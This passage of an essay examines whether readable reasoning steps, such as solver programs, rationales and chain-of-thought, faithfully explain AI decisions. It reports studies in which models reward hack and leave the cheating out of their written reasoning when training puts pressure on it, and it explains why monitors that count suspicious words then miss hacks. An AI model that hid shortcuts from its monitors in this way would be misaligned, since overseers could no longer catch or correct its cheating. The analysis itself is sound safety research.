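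|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | Approve if there are no missed payments | Approved |
| Second | 2 | 0 | Approve if the applicant has been at the address for 3 years | Rejected |

Each program shows exactly how the solver reached its result. But the two applicants are alike on both measures, and neither program shows why the model wrote a different rule for each. The reason could be the second applicant's surname, which appears in neither program.

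A program allows a remedy that a rationale does not. The bank can run the first applicant's program on the second, or require one program for all applications. With a single program, people need to examine the choice of rule only once, and the language model can no longer adapt the rule to the person. The system then amounts to a published set of rules of the kind Rudin recommends, and how the rules were first drafted no longer matters much.

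*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design for logic problems and says its reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition combines two properties. The solver's steps are faithful to the formulation it was given, even if that formulation is wrong. If the formulation is correct, the answer also follows from the problem, regardless of why the language model wrote it that way. That second property is probably all a user needs for a logic puzzle, but it helps little with the loan, because there is no single correct way to turn an application into a rule.

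More recent systems try to make the translation more reliable. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that language models may make translation errors, and relaxes the strict logic when the solver cannot find a unique answer. *SymbolLKG* (2026) first arranges the problem as a graph, then turns entities into variables and constraints into assertions. If the solver reports an error, the language model keeps revising the code until it executes or time runs out. *SymbolLKG* describes the resulting level of trust as "fundamentally unattainable" with ordinary chain-of-thought.

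That is true only of the solver's part. A program can run without errors and still encode the wrong problem. If a puzzle requires three people to have different ages and the translation leaves this out, the solver will find ages that satisfy the remaining conditions and report no error.

*VeryTrace* (2026) does check the meaning. It translates reasoning from ordinary language into a formal version, and once that version passes a syntax check, another language model scores from 1 to 10 how closely it matches the original. A score of 7 or 8 allows minor omissions, but omitting one condition can change an answer. The scoring model is also as opaque as the translator. Even a perfect match would show only that the formal version represents the written reasoning, not that the first model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

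### When the second part also sees the question

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary language instead of a program. A large language model writes a rationale for each answer choice in a multiple-choice question. A much smaller model then reads the question, the choices and the rationales, and scores each choice.

*PINTO*'s reason for writing several rationales is close to Zheng and colleagues' objection. *PINTO* argues that if the large model wrote only one, it would have to make an "early decision", and the small model would merely recover the answer from the text. Writing a rationale for every choice resembles the unbiased collection of evidence that Zheng and colleagues wanted from a selector. But this does not make the large model neutral, because *PINTO* assumes that the model will find accurate support only for the right answer. The large model may therefore still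 settle the question by arguing well for one choice and badly for the others. It cannot develop a private code with the small model, though, because it stays frozen while the small model trains.

The small model can also answer from the question alone, so the rationales are not guaranteed to explain its answers. Wang and colleagues try to discourage this by training the small model to be less confident when the rationale is hidden or has 30 per cent of its words replaced at random.

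To test whether the small model depended on the rationales, they gave it rationales that the large model had written for a different question with the same answer choices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. The last row is the normal score minus the reported fall in performance.

| Small model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without rationales | 58.7 | 55.9 |
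| *PINTO*, normal rationales | 61.7 | 58.9 |
| *PINTO*, rationales for another question | 59.1 | 57.3 |

The wrong rationales lowered accuracy by only 2.6 and 1.6 points, and the small model still did slightly better than one that had never seen a rationale. Wang and colleagues present the drop as evidence of faithfulness because it was larger than the drop for the methods they compared. That comparison is fair, but most of the small model's accuracy evidently did not depend on rationales that fitted the question. The test may slightly understate the dependence, because a rationale for "blotter" is likely to mention that blotting paper absorbs ink even if the large model wrote it for a different question.

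*PINTO*'s rationales influenced some answers and made little difference to many others, and a user reading them could not tell which. To restore the guarantee, a developer would have to withhold the question from the small model. The large model's choice of argument would then matter more, because the small model would have only that argument to use.

### Written reasoning as a warning sign

Current language models write out long reasoning before they answer or act, and AI companies check this reasoning for problems. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, describes this monitoring as a promising way to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. The alternative, having people check the models' actions by hand, becomes impractical as the actions grow longer and more complex. In OpenAI's example, a model was supposed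 to repair a small code repository, and its reasoning revealed that it was cheating.

This proposal does not claim that the model's reasoning is faithful by construction. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, with access to the whole task throughout. The proposal's value depends on whether models that cheat tend to mention it in their reasoning, and training can change that.

A small training run at Google, not part of any production model, illustrates this. The model's written reasoning was visible to whatever assigned the reward, so training put direct pressure on the text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, hacking-related words became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of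 hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, as the hack-like features did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the text caused the drop in suspicious words, though the run was small and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

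As with label encoding, the readable step affects the training score, and the system can improve its score by making that step less informative. A length penalty favors a selector that leaves out the word "Iran", and a lower reward for admitted shortcuts favors a language model that doesn't mention them.

A selector that encodes the label has to pass it to the predictor through the rationale, so tests such as EVAL-X have a signal to detect. The language model, however, doesn't need to pass the shortcut through its visible text, because its later computation can draw on the task directly. An unmentioned hack may therefore leave no trace in the reasoning. This makes it closer to the omission of a control-flow feature than to a code, except that the omitted fact need not be recoverable from the text. Google's figures also don't show whether the model replaced the suspicious words with harmless-looking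 ones. Such a substitution would be a code in the full sense, and a filter on suspicious words would encourage it.

One response is to keep the reasoning out of the reward, which the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn favours in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. The training he describes ends with a stage that rewards only outcomes, to put as little selection pressure on the reasoning as possible. He acknowledges that an earlier stage, in which the model imitates examples, puts some pressure on the reasoning.

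Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it faithful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained openly available models on tasks where they could cheat. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. The models in these runs learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The likely explanation is that the original model would have described an honest attempt, so the penalty discouraged writing anything else, although nobody intended it to penalise admissions of cheating.

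Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that the problem can arise even when the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. He considers an agent that earns points for completing its mission and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success is worth 10 points, the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time within the rules and 90 per cent of the time outside them, and the monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 20 points. Keeping the rules then earns 6 points on average, and breaking them earns 9 − 2 = 7. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leads to violations, including reasoning that excuses them. This argument about incentives doesn't establish how often this happens, but it means that an honest-looking justification could be a product of training even if nobody graded the justifications.

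### Trust that comes from testing

Researchers on the other side of the argument test whether explanations are useful in practice, rather than trying to make them faithful by construction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies its prediction test to 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its explanation.

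The related questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the odd inputs that deleting or inserting words can create. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

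If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33 per cent. All 18 models scored between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw a model's written reasoning instead of its explanation to users.

A model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how that particular model decides, beyond a plausible justification of the answer. For a rationale, the corresponding check would be whether the selected words predict the whole model's behaviour better than words that an outsider picked to justify the same label.

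Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, so the principle that justified its first answer would have led a reader to predict the second one wrongly.

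In predictions of income, changing a person's level of education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely. Changing their sex, race or age, where a misleading explanation would be most worrying, did not make one more likely. The researchers think most failures come from difficulty in describing how the model used important features, rather than from an attempt to hide bias.

Two limits matter for safety. The first is that each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can give different answers to the same input, and that even a missing comma can change the result. Some of the misleading cases may therefore have been borderline questions on which the model would have changed its answer anyway. The second is that the tasks gave the models little reason to conceal anything.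 Google's run shows that models can become less open about shortcuts under pressure, so a good score on questions about heart disease is weak evidence about what a model will disclose when it could be penalised for cheating.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are more doubtful about faithfulness but still see a use for explanations. They want researchers to judge explanations partly by whether people can act on them, but also insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible only if people act on explanations in different ways. A developer who repairs a model based on its explanation needs that explanation to describe the model accurately. But a doctor who receives arguments for and against several diagnoses can check them against the patient's records, so it doesn't matter much how the model produced them.

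They therefore suggest that in high-stakes work, a language model could supply arguments and leave the decision to a person. This is risky too, because people often find explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. For autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, Herrewijnen and colleagues say that explanations are insufficient without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability. That limit is sensible, since nobody checks the argument before the system acts on it.

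### When a readable step supports a safety claim

The easiest claims to support are about information the system did not have. If a bank wants to show that its model did not use an applicant's sex, it can delete that information before the first part of the system receives the application. The guarantee then covers the whole system for the deleted information. Omitting it only from the program or rationale is not enough, because the first part may have read it. Even after the deletion, the model might infer the applicant's sex from a first name or a former employer, so the claim also depends on whether the bank removed such clues.

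Claims about how a system chooses its actions require more. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robots that write out their reasoning before they move, distinguishes reasoning that merely matches the robot's behaviour from reasoning that causes it. In the second case, each step depends only on the one before:

P(z₁, …, z_K, a | o) = P(z₁ | o) × P(z₂ | z₁) × … × P(a | z_K)

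Here, o is what the robot observes, z₁ to z_K are the written steps, and a is the action. Suppose the last step is "move the cup away from the edge". If the equation holds, changing the camera image while keeping that sentence fixed will not affect how the robot chooses its movement, but changing the sentence can. An engineer can test both predictions. The condition is demanding because the last sentence must contain everything the arm needs, including where the cup is. Even if the equation holds, it doesn't explain the first factor, P(z₁ | o). This factor corresponds to the selector in a rationale model, and if the robot has overlooked a child's hand beside the cup, the error will be in this factor.

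The second part must also interpret the readable step as people do. A fixed solver and a person checking a quotation both meet this condition, but a network trained jointly with the writer may not. Where developers cannot avoid joint training, they can give the readable step to an independent judge and see whether it reaches the same result, though a match would not rule out a dominant selector.

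The best available evidence for the first part comes from changing the input and having the model write a new program. If the bank's model writes different rules for applicants who differ only in surname, the programs do not explain its decisions, even if the solver runs them faithfully. Such tests need to cover the situations the safety claim is about. A claim that a model will disclose cheating needs tests in which the model would benefit from cheating and might not be caught. Even then, an audit that finds nothing may have missed a rare input that triggers the problem.

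Developers also have to know how training affected the readable step. It is less useful as a warning if a reward, a length limit or a similarity penalty has shaped it, and a model that can closely control its own reasoning may need less pressure to leave something out. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still controls its reasoning better than all current models, and nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

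Even when reasoning meets these conditions, it is better evidence of danger than of safety. Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is a strong reason to stop the system, whether or not it fully accounts for the computation. Reasoning that mentions no such plan is weaker evidence that the system is safe. At the end of Google's run, a monitor that caught every hack mentioned in the reasoning would still have missed 36.4 per cent of all hacks. If the model hacked ten times and each hack had the same independent chance of going unmentioned, the probability of missing all ten would be about 1 in 24,000. Monitoring would therefore soon detect repeated cheating, but it would miss a single harmful act more than a third of the time. If the model has learned to omit one kind of shortcut from its reasoning, the chances are not independent, and ten records that don't mention that shortcut are no better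 evidence of safety than one.
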